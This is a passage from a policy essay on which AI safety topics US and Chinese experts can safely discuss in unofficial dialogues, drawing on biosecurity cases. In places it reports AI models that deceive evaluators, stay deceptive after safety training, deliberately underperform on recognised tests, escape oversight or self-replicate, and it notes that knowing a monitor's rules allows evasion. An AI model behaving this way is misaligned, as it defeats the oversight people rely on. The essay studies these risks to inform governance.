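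One of the six villages was Kashino. In 1986 the Americans had shown Nikiforov a *New York Times* article in which émigrés said Kashino was in the path of an airborne cloud. He said he had never heard of the place and compared such stories to the exaggerated reports of Mark Twain's death.

### What sincere witnesses can establish

Some of the Soviet doctors may have believed the account they gave the Americans. Yampolskaya said she had known nothing about the epidemiology until she heard a colleague explain it to Meselson in August 1986. Even a completely honest doctor could have helped only a little, because, as Meselson noted in 1988, doctors can hardly tell airborne anthrax from the food-borne kind by the symptoms. The decisive evidence was on a map that the people who treated the patients did not have.

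A government can also choose whom to send. Suppose an American listener thought at first that the two explanations were equally likely. If meat really was the cause, say there was a 90% chance that Moscow would send convincing doctors who believed in it. If the army was to blame, finding such doctors would be harder but still possible, say 60%. Then hearing them should raise the probability of tainted meat from 50% to

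0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The doctors' sincerity is little evidence that their assurances were true if the government would have found sincere doctors either way. Similarly, an AI researcher's honest statement that her country has no secret project to build autonomous cyberweapons is weak evidence, because nobody would have told her if there were one.

Unofficial talks can produce leads that others can check later, as they did in the Sverdlovsk case. Yampolskaya co-authored the 1994 article, and Burgasov supplied documents on the livestock deaths. The article also thanks the Soviet biologist who had co-chaired the 1986 meeting. But the talks deserve only limited credit, because the researchers could not enter the city until there was a new government, and by May 1992 the Russian press was already quoting President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible.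 The researchers' strongest evidence, such as the wind records, did not depend on trusting any official.

The reverse also happened when the Soviet Union did not believe a true assurance. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the army destroy its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme existed. The United States had encouraged this belief with a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call a "horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Private scientists can hardly repair such damage,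 since they may not know what their own intelligence services have told the other side.

The false assurance may not have done much harm, because the Reagan administration did not take Lederberg's advice. In December 1987 the administration told Congress that the Soviet account still did not fit the information it had. A government with no other evidence might have listened to its scientists. Participants who report back to officials should therefore separate what they saw from what somebody told them, and say who chose the witnesses.

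### Later dialogues on laboratory safety and conduct

More recent biological dialogues have mostly avoided both problems by choosing different subjects. In July 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group in Baltimore, and Tianjin University held a one-day meeting in Washington on safety and security in synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms. More than 100 people attended, according to the Center's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019). With that many people present, the organisers could hardly have expected anything to stay secret. The topics were broad and included how the technology might change society and the economy.

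The same centre has held unofficial talks with experts from Southeast Asia since 2014, first from Singapore and later from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. The talks deal largely with detecting and responding to outbreaks. Participants can compare how their countries would share samples or trace contacts without anyone explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily. They also don't need to agree on who might be planning an attack, because responding to an epidemic takes much the same work whether it began naturally, by accident or in an attack.

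Other organisations have made similar choices. Since 2015 the US National Academies have run meetings with Chinese scientists on emerging infections, laboratory safety and global health security. In April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association held an online Track II meeting that focused on defining key terms and sharing practical approaches (NTI, 2024). The AI glossary projects do similar work.

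The most visible result is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct that cover matters such as training, managing risks during research and considering misuse before publishing results. China and Pakistan led the effort, and scientists from more than 20 countries, including some from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins, finished the text in July after dozens of rounds of discussion. Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* reported that a senior Chinese diplomat presented it at a symposium in Geneva under the Biological Weapons Convention. A document that university scientists had helped to write therefore reached the official forum within months, while the Chinese and US governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19.

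The guidelines contain no instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The drawback is that they are voluntary, and nobody inspects laboratories to check compliance. They might make a careless scientist more careful, but they would not have stopped Ovchinnikov. It is also hard to tell how much the drafters avoided sensitive subjects out of caution, since general principles are easier to agree on anyway.

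A dialogue can agree in advance on which records laboratories should keep and share after an accident. Once an accident has happened and a government has a reputation to protect, it is probably too late for an unofficial meeting to get those records. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, the secret police seized the doctors' records, and the truth took more than a decade to come out. *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, describes how this history drew new interest during the search for the origin of Covid-19.

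### Redacting the bird flu papers

Some biological information helps both defenders and attackers, and the obvious compromise is to publish it without the dangerous parts. Scientists and officials tried this in the winter of 2011–2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, had each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

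In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The argument was that a flu pandemic could kill millions of people, and that withholding the method would at least delay anyone who wanted to copy it.

The argument against withholding the details was partly about public health. Laboratories that monitor flu in birds wanted to know which mutations to look for, and many of them were in countries where the virus was circulating. The board had accepted that people with a good reason should get the full papers, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified or for stopping them from passing the papers on. It was also rather late to withhold the details, because Fouchier had presented his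 findings at a conference in Malta in September, and reviewers and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts.

Redaction would have removed the data but left the idea, because readers of the conclusions would still learn that such a virus could be made. The dispute then created an attention hazard by putting two specialised flu papers in newspapers around the world. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within months. Fouchier had meanwhile clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, so some of the early alarm had come from a misunderstanding.

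There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers. That is only partly reassuring, because misuse could be very unlikely and still harmful enough to worry about. The case is stronger evidence for agreeing on redaction rules in advance. METR and Anthropic agreed on who could redact what before METR wrote its report, while the flu researchers had finished their experiments and begun to talk about them before anyone proposed cuts. Participants in a dialogue are in an even worse position than the journals, because they can't edit what they have already said.

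### Warning about mirror life before anyone can make it

Another group of biologists chose to speak early and in public. Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a few researchers hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards that goal, warned against doing so in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

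The case for publishing rests mostly on timing. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so readers could not act on the warning as they could on complete instructions. Few laboratories were working towards one, and nobody had yet built a career or a company on making one. Funders needed to know about the danger before they could refuse to pay for such work on those grounds, and outside experts had to be able to read the argument to check it for mistakes.

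On the other side, the article may have given a future attacker an idea he would never have had, and nobody can take it back. A long report on why an organism would be so dangerous also gives an attacker reasons to make it. Some chemists object because they fear that public alarm will lead to restrictions on their research into longer-lasting drugs, which uses mirror-image molecules that carry no such danger.

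The scientists' decision to warn publicly looks reasonable, mainly because secrecy would not have lasted. Others could have worked out the danger from basic biology, perhaps after somebody had already made most of the parts. Nobody knows whether the warning works, and the absence of mirror bacteria today is not evidence either way, since nobody expected any so soon. The same reasoning applies to an AI danger that is still some years off and whose description contains no method, but not to a weakness in a model already in use, which an attacker could exploit the same day.

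An early warning also has to reach researchers in other countries. One of the leading laboratories for mirror-image molecules is at Westlake University in Hangzhou, and a confidential briefing to officials in Washington would not have persuaded the scientists there.

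## Choosing topics: safe to discuss, worth discussing and possible to discuss

The scientists who warned about mirror life could make their whole argument from published biology. Guest and Williams looked for AI topics that people could likewise discuss using published information. They treat a topic as low-risk if people can discuss it usefully without two kinds of non-public information: technical details that would help others build AI systems, and facts about how capable anyone's systems are.

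In practice, this test applies to questions more than to subjects, because a natural follow-up question can make a safe conversation about regulation unsafe. The table applies the test to the main governance topics.

| Topic | A question that passes | A nearby question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer practices | Should outside auditors examine a powerful model before release? | What did the auditors of your latest model need to see? |
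| National regulation | Does one national regulator work better than several? | Which risks should regulators tackle first, given what your unreleased models can do? |
| International institutions and red lines | What would count as an AI system copying itself without approval? | Which red line is your next model closest to crossing? |
| Spread to third countries | When should researchers hold back a paper that others could misuse? | How do your engineers protect model weights from theft? |
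| Pathways to catastrophe | What follows from published experiments on deceptive models? | What worrying behaviour have you seen in models you haven't released? |

Most questions about how companies ought to behave are safe to discuss. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have published frameworks that set out which precautions they will take at each level of capability, and people can debate whether the levels make sense without knowing which level any current model has reached. Guest and Williams also point to a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which experts strongly supported practices such as outside audits and red teaming. The institutions listed in the survey are all Western, so Chinese experts may know of good practices that it missed, and it is safe to ask about them. The details of a particular audit are more sensitive, because someone explaining how a company checks a model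 for misuse may have to describe the model's design or training data.

Dialogue participants have more regulation to discuss than they did when Guest and Williams wrote. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023 and has recently updated them for human-like AI and for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules cover companies that offer a generative AI service to the public, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Separate guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, mentions models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. But China's current rules do not give an independent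 evaluator a continuing role inside a lab during training, an arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed in the United States. A Chinese legal scholar and an American company lawyer could discuss at length whether that is a good idea using only public documents, but they could not safely discuss what such an evaluator had found.

On international governance, participants can compare possible models for a new AI body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or the UN's climate science panel, and work out what complying with a red line would mean. Guest and Williams admit that the discussion would be more productive if someone could cite experiments on unreleased systems to show which dangers are coming first. But citing those experiments would also start to leak sensitive information.

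Measures to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries need an extra check on whether knowing their details makes them easier to get around. Publication norms pass, since knowing a journal's policy on withholding papers does not get anyone a withheld paper, but a description of how a company guards its model weights fails. Guest and Williams expect talks on this subject to reduce proliferation overall, even if a little know-how passes between the two countries. This depends on China wanting to limit the spread, which they treat as an open question. Chinese companies release almost all their models for anyone to download, so a Chinese participant may see a proposal for tighter control as an attack on that business strategy.

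Discussions of pathways to catastrophe can draw on a lot of published research. Guest and Williams give the example of *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues found that deceptive language models stayed deceptive after existing safety training. People in both countries can discuss what developers should do if they cannot rely on that training alone. Such conversations already happen. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China about two weeks before the May 2026 summit, on which they discussed, as private researchers, the loss of human control over AI. As with an agenda, the choice of emphasis can reveal sensitive information even if every fact is public. Taking the list of pathways from a published report and giving each pathway equal time would hide most of this.

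The test does not catch attention hazards, so it works better for governance topics than for anything resembling step-by-step instructions. How strictly to apply it depends on the participants. For example, a law professor with no inside knowledge of a lab can try to answer every question in the right-hand column without revealing anything sensitive.

### Value, feasibility and the choice of track

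A safe topic can still be a waste of time, so an organiser should also consider value and feasibility. Value is how much progress on the topic would reduce serious risks. Feasibility is the chance that people from the two countries could make progress on it and that somebody could act on the result. Topics often meet some of the three criteria but not others. The effect of AI on young people's jobs is safe and politically easy to discuss, but discussing it does little to prevent a catastrophe. Test results for unreleased models would be very useful to the other side, which is much of the reason they are unsafe to share.

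Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, approached feasibility through documents. They compared more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, looking for subjects on which both sides already held similar positions. They then set aside topics that were too sensitive or too entangled in existing disputes, and assigned the rest to the people best placed to discuss them:

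- The two governments should discuss national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, either in existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or in new ones.
- Industry groups should bring in Chinese companies, or set up separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of content came from.
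- Track II dialogues should take up new approaches to safety and governance, especially where the two sides may already agree.

Leaving national capabilities to official talks makes sense for sensitive information, because officials, unlike professors, can decide what to reveal. New ideas suit unofficial meetings because no government yet has a position on them to defend. But this division leaves Track II with the subjects on which the documents offer the least guidance.

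Comparing documents can mislead because two governments can use the same words and mean different things. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he may have meant protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as much as protecting users. Comparisons also go out of date. The Chinese framework that names self-improving and deceptive models came out after Siddiqui and colleagues compared the documents, so there is probably more common ground on those risks than they could find.

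Even where the two governments agree, they may have no one who can carry out the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. This makes technical topics harder to discuss in official talks and makes unofficial talks more useful, because the people who understand the models can at least meet there.

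### What thirteen experts thought

As a fellow at the think tank GovAI, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel polled two groups on twelve possible topics for official US-China talks on AI safety. He published the poll in September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage of the planned dialogue. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in Track II meetings about it.

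Everyone rated each topic's feasibility and value from 1 to 5. Kimmel defined feasibility as the chance that talks between governments could lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Four topics led on the two ratings combined:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
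- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Both groups thought cooperation on the issues was valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two countries had already reached an understanding, and using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

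History supports the officials' scepticism. Kimmel recalls the promise that the two governments made during Xi's 2015 state visit not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages". The promise was unenforceable and did not last, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. People who have sat through such negotiations will give even an attractive proposal a lower feasibility rating almost automatically. They may also miss what has changed, since most of their experience comes from other subjects and the Track II participants know more about AI. It would be reasonable to give more weight to the officials' ratings on feasibility and to the Track II group's ratings on value, while remembering that people who spend their careers on a risk usually think it is important.

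Thirteen people cannot settle much. Suppose the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would then be

√(1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 0.56 points

and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.2 points either way. On any single topic, the groups would have to differ by more than a point, on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The pattern across nearly all the topics is more convincing, but the same thirteen people produced every rating, and two or three habitual optimists could account for a lot of it.

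How Kimmel found his participants matters more than the arithmetic, because former officials who think talks with China are pointless may be less likely to know him or to reply. All seven officials were his professional contacts, and he found the other six participants through contacts and referrals. The officials had all served the US government, so their feasibility ratings are partly American guesses about what Beijing would accept.

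The poll is still useful for planning a Track II meeting, but its feasibility ratings are about governments, so a low rating can be a reason to discuss a topic unofficially first. All four leading topics concern weapons or the people who might use them, and the most useful facts about these are often secret. Few of the topics that experts value most therefore pass the safety test easily.

### What Chinese experts want on the agenda

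Beijing has not published a clear agenda, and Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that this has left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. China's foreign ministry has mostly offered principles. After the September summit, its spokesman spoke of respect, fairness and reciprocity, and of a central role for the United Nations, Yeni Şafak reported.

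Chinese scholars have been more specific. Writing in *AI* in November 2024, Sun and Zhang (2024) divided the agenda into technological safety, which covers faults in the systems such as bias, vulnerabilities and loss of control, and application security, which covers what people and states do with them. They wanted Track II meetings before official talks to find out where the two sides disagree, and again afterwards to work out the practical details. They also suggested that governments could authorise such meetings, which would make the participants more useful but somewhat less independent.

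Xiao's September 2026 proposal borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the science of AI risk. The first is misuse by non-state actors, which Xiao considers the most promising area for early cooperation. For example, the governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The second is malfunction, where the two sides could compare how they test models and report failures. The third is systemic risk, such as harm to children and job losses. Xiao thinks this may be the least politically sensitive category and therefore the easiest place to show goodwill.

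American proposals tend to be narrower. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) suggests starting with cyberattacks, unreliable AI that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, and AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It does not include employment or child safety. The two sides' lists still overlap a lot, and misuse by non-state actors is near the top of almost all of them.

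Some of the Chinese conditions concern how the talks are run. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges to be reciprocal. In aisafetychina's summary, she warns that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington defines alone, and that AI security should not become a reason to treat open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. An American organiser who asks Chinese participants to comment on a finished framework will probably get a poor reception, even if the framework is safe to discuss.

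There is a case for an opening session on jobs and child protection when participants do not know each other yet, even though these topics look like padding to someone worried about catastrophe. But they should not take up most of the second day.

### Whether export controls belong on the agenda

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the subject most likely to dominate a meeting. Guest and Williams were unsure whether discussing them in Track II dialogues would be productive and left the question out.

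People who agree on little else want to keep safety talks separate from disputes over access to technology. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and favours much tighter controls, wants a dialogue that covers only safety. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI or press China to give up open-source models. They would also leave out Chinese access to the most capable American models, which the analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive". Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already deal with them. Sun Chenghao, the co-author of the 2024 proposal, told AFP in May 2026 that moving chips to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24.

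But Sun and Zhang had also argued that talking about AI while suppressing the other side's technology is contradictory and unlikely to build trust. A Chinese expert can accept that chips should be left off a dialogue's agenda and still think that American chip policy makes the dialogue less credible. The official channel has not fully separated AI from trade either, because its first session, in September, took place within the trade negotiations, as Global Times reported.

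Unofficial meetings can discuss semiconductors if they choose to. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that former officials and experts discussed them together with AI at a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. That meeting was meant to cover economic disputes, so discussing chips did not distract from its purpose.

The safety test helps here too. People can use published rules and trade figures to argue about whether the controls are justified and what they cost each country. Discussing which loopholes smugglers use is less safe, because an American who explains where enforcement is weak may help someone get round it, and a Chinese participant who explains how a company obtained its chips may get that company into trouble. It is probably best to hold the policy argument in a separate economic dialogue and not to discuss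 the loopholes at all. A safety meeting could allow a short period at the start for complaints, since some participants will feel obliged to make them.

### Are the safe topics empty?

If participants can use only public information, they could read it without meeting. Guest and Williams weaken their own position by conceding that non-public facts would make discussion of red lines and safety risks more productive. People have also been holding conferences for years on many of the questions that pass the test.

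Participants can't tell from reading a document whether the other side takes it seriously. Guest and Williams consider common knowledge important, meaning that participants know others share their concerns. If American researchers believe that Chinese developers have never heard of deceptive models, they may expect recklessness and plan for it. An afternoon's discussion of a published paper can correct that belief without anyone revealing anything about an unreleased system.

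The test also allows some private opinions, though it rules out non-public technical details and non-public facts about capabilities. For example, a former Chinese official's view of which proposals Beijing would reject at once is not in any document, and it may be the most useful thing an American participant learns. Guest and Williams warn that exploring a government's intentions can reveal its AI strategy, and from there its capabilities. Still, saying that a government would never accept inspectors reveals much less about a model than sharing a test score does.

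MacCarthy and Schonander defend modest talks on other grounds. They adopt an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that the two countries should act in parallel. Each would describe how it deals with a risk and adopt whatever it finds useful, regardless of what the other does. In their reading of the 2024 nuclear statement, neither country's decision to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons depended on the other's agreement, and the two governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. That is a fair description, but it also shows how little such an exchange may change. If both governments would have kept humans in control anyway, the statement's benefit was reassurance.

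So the objection is partly right. Discussing safe topics can produce shared vocabulary, reassurance and proposals for officials to consider, but it is a poor way to find out how dangerous the latest models are. An organiser who promises funders that information has either misunderstood the agenda or plans to break the rules.

### The case against talking

McGuire makes the most developed sceptical argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit. He puts China eight months behind the United States and argues that Beijing cares more about closing this gap than about non-state actors with dangerous models, and so treats safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Americans sent technical experts to describe shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip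 controls. He adds that China has long refused serious arms control, that it would probably not keep an agreement that constrained its AI, and that nobody could verify whether it did.

McGuire therefore concludes that the United States should first widen its lead to eighteen or twenty-four months by tightening export controls. He argues that China would accept real limits only if it felt far behind and feared American AI. He rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Chinese leaders' minds, although he thinks the original crisis made the nuclear agreements of 1963 possible.

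MacCarthy and Schonander give a more mundane explanation for Geneva. They say the delegations were mismatched, and the diplomats talked about politics because that is their profession. Both explanations fit what happened, but a government that wanted a technical discussion could have sent engineers, so the choice of delegation is some evidence for McGuire's explanation. It is weak evidence about Track II meetings, because their organisers can invite engineers themselves.

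McGuire's conclusion is also milder than his argument. He accepts a dialogue limited to safety and says it could build relationships for later negotiations. After the September summit, he said talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He mainly objects to expecting an agreement soon or relaxing export controls to get one.

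Other critics worry about the talks themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Kimmel reports the view that China gains from drawn-out talks because they delay changes to a status quo it likes. Others complain that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue.

The complaints about delay and concessions apply mainly to official talks. A country can use a dialogue to gain time only if the other side postpones something it would otherwise do, and a president seems unlikely to postpone sanctions for an academic workshop. Even official talks have a mixed record of delaying such measures. Sun and Zhang complained that the United States went on imposing technology restrictions after the Geneva meeting. In the summer of 2026, with a new dialogue already agreed, Bessent publicly raised the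 possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A sceptic of dialogue could reply that he only raised the possibility. Xiao's article gives the sceptic stronger support, because it asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If the talks took place every few months, honouring that request would amount to a standing concession.

The fear of giving away a lead also applies to unofficial meetings, and McGuire's figures make it more serious. If the lead is only eight months, a remark that saves Chinese developers one month removes an eighth of it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the planned official talks would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power, because they are voluntary measures to reduce misunderstanding. That is true of the talks as governments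 have described them, but for any particular meeting it depends on the participants keeping to questions like those on the left of the table.

A popular reply to the sceptics is that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, an argument that *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) attributes to former US officials. This may well persuade a hawkish senator, but from Beijing's side, an American learning about Chinese vulnerabilities is the unintended disclosure that Guest and Williams worry about. Chinese officials who read the argument will tell their experts to say less. Defenders of Track II would do better to argue that both sides gain from meetings at which neither learns the other's weaknesses.

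A more modest defence is that trying risks little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepted that scepticism about official dialogue was appropriate after 2024, but argued that AI belonged on the agenda because Chinese models would soon be able to find software flaws, as American ones had, and would pose the same risks. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, wrote in September 2026 that it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening", given how fast the technology was moving. This argument is persuasive for a meeting on public information, where failure wastes air fares and a few days of people's time. It is much less persuasive for a meeting that can succeed only if participants share secrets, because they would have to share them before finding out whether the other side was serious.

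## Technical topics: safety methods, evaluations and verification

Most governance questions are safe to discuss because people can answer them without knowing how anyone's models work. Technical safety research is harder to discuss safely because the useful part is often the detail. Guest and Williams still put three research areas on their 2024 list of low-risk topics. They expected each to have small capability externalities, meaning that a rival who learned the methods could make its systems safer but not much more capable.

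### Three research areas that looked safe in 2024

Multi-agent safety research studies the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Even simple programs can cause harm this way. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Guest and Williams expected this research to add little capability because it improves the interactions and changes the individual systems little. It also suits an international meeting because neither country can, on its own, fix a bad interaction between its systems and the other's.

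Power aversion covers methods that stop a system from acquiring money, access or influence beyond what its task requires. These resources help with almost any long-term goal, so a capable system might pursue them even if nobody told it to. The methods may well make a system less capable, because one that avoids gaining power will do worse at jobs that need a lot of influence.

Anomaly detection means noticing when a model behaves strangely or receives an input very unlike its training data. It does not improve the model's answers, and false alarms slow the model down.

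Guest and Williams warned that all three kinds of technique may depend on the details of the system they protect, so explaining them can reveal information about that system. They were also wary of sharing filters against misuse, because the two countries disagree about what misuse is. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a filter that blocks bomb recipes can be adapted to block political criticism.

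### What changed when companies began selling agents

In 2024 most people used AI through a chat window. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but buyers hesitate because they don't trust them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adoption, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". If that is right, some of the research that Guest and Williams expected to have little commercial or military value is now quite valuable in those terms.

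Multi-agent safety has changed the most. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one project needs to stop them from undoing each other's work or passing on each other's mistakes. Methods for doing this count as safety research, but they also make the product work, and they would help an army or a group of hackers in the same way. Research on how agents with different owners should treat each other is still fairly safe to share. For example, an agent needs a way to prove whom it acts for, and any such system works only if both sides know the rules.

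The case for power aversion has held up better. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts unless the agent stays within its permissions, so these methods increase sales without helping an agent break into anything. Computer security experts have also long recommended giving a program only the access it needs, and the Singapore report lists this among its ten principles for managing agents.

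Anomaly detection, like power aversion, lets companies use agents more widely without making the agents more capable. But someone who knows exactly what triggers a particular company's monitor can avoid triggering it. Participants can discuss how well detection works in general, but should not disclose the rules of any monitor in use.

Whether faster adoption counts as proliferation depends partly on the definition. Guest and Williams worried about economic competition as well as weapons, so faster adoption is hard to exclude from their concerns. However, there may be little left to keep secret, because staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore report in a personal capacity, and its public companion volume on agents draws on what leading developers do. The published principles can stay on the low-risk list, but the engineering behind a company's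 own teams of agents should probably come off it.

### Tests for attack and tests for escape

Guest and Williams divided dangerous-capability evaluations into two kinds. Some test for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Others test for what they called evasive capabilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, such as the ability to copy itself to a server its developer does not control. They favoured sharing technical methods only for the second kind of evaluation.

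Their main reason is that a method that works well for testing whether a model can help with weapons also works well for someone who wants that help. A model may have an ability that it does not show when someone simply asks, so evaluators use careful prompts or extra training to draw it out, a process called elicitation. Guest and Williams add that a rival that cannot measure its own offensive capabilities will find it harder to plan to use them.

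They found it harder to imagine a government using evasive capabilities against another country. A model that escapes its operators is a problem for those operators first, and everyone benefits if foreign laboratories notice the danger in time. They suggested that participants could share testing methods they had found but not published, an exception to their usual reliance on public information.

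A model needs much the same skills to escape as to do ordinary work. To copy itself and keep running, it has to plan a long task, use tools and recover from errors, and customers pay for agents that can do this. Guest and Williams warned that METR's work on testing whether models can replicate autonomously might help anyone trying to design better agents, whatever the purpose.

Evasive capabilities have also become easier to imagine as a weapon. In July 2026, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A model that could spread between servers against its operator's wishes could presumably also do so if its operator told it to.

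Sharing a well-known elicitation method gives away less than it did in 2024, because every leading developer now builds agents and has learned the basics. Sharing an unpublished method could still give away a lot. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and someone could pass on a similar trick in a few seconds.

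It would therefore make more sense to sort evaluation methods by what they do than by the danger they test for. Some elicit more ability from a model. Others help people judge whether a result is trustworthy, for example by checking whether the model saw the questions in training or how much access the auditors had. Participants can share the second kind fairly freely. Some models recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which Casper and Mindermann treat as a growing problem. Methods for dealing with this can be of either kind, because detecting it helps people judge the result, but recovering the hidden ability is elicitation.

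Discussing even a harmless method can reveal how capable a participant's models are. Some lessons about testing apply only to models above a certain capability level, so a participant who has learned them probably has such a model.

### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues considered joint research as well as conversation, and examined four risks. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or advance a rival's. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, estimating the threat to a country's digital infrastructure may require researchers to describe that infrastructure. Cooperation might also let a partner commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

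They then rated four areas of work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means procedures for checking claims about AI systems or the resources behind them. Protocols are written standards and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software, and evaluations include joint testing.

| Area | Advances the field | Advances a rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
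|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable topic because drafting them mostly involves writing down what everyone already knows. Participants could agree on what a company's safety framework should contain, or set standards for protecting model weights without describing anyone's defences. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries, though Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

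Verification is a suitable topic for Track II dialogues because it confirms a claim without seeking new facts. Investigating what data a company used to train a model might teach a rival a lot, while verifying the company's statement that it used a particular dataset gives a yes or no answer. The parties can also agree beforehand on what to check. For example, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

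The two higher ratings for verification reflect risks that arise in practice. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a partner who helps to design a checking device may build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although partners who share the cluster are more likely to notice this. Evaluation software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, poses much less risk.

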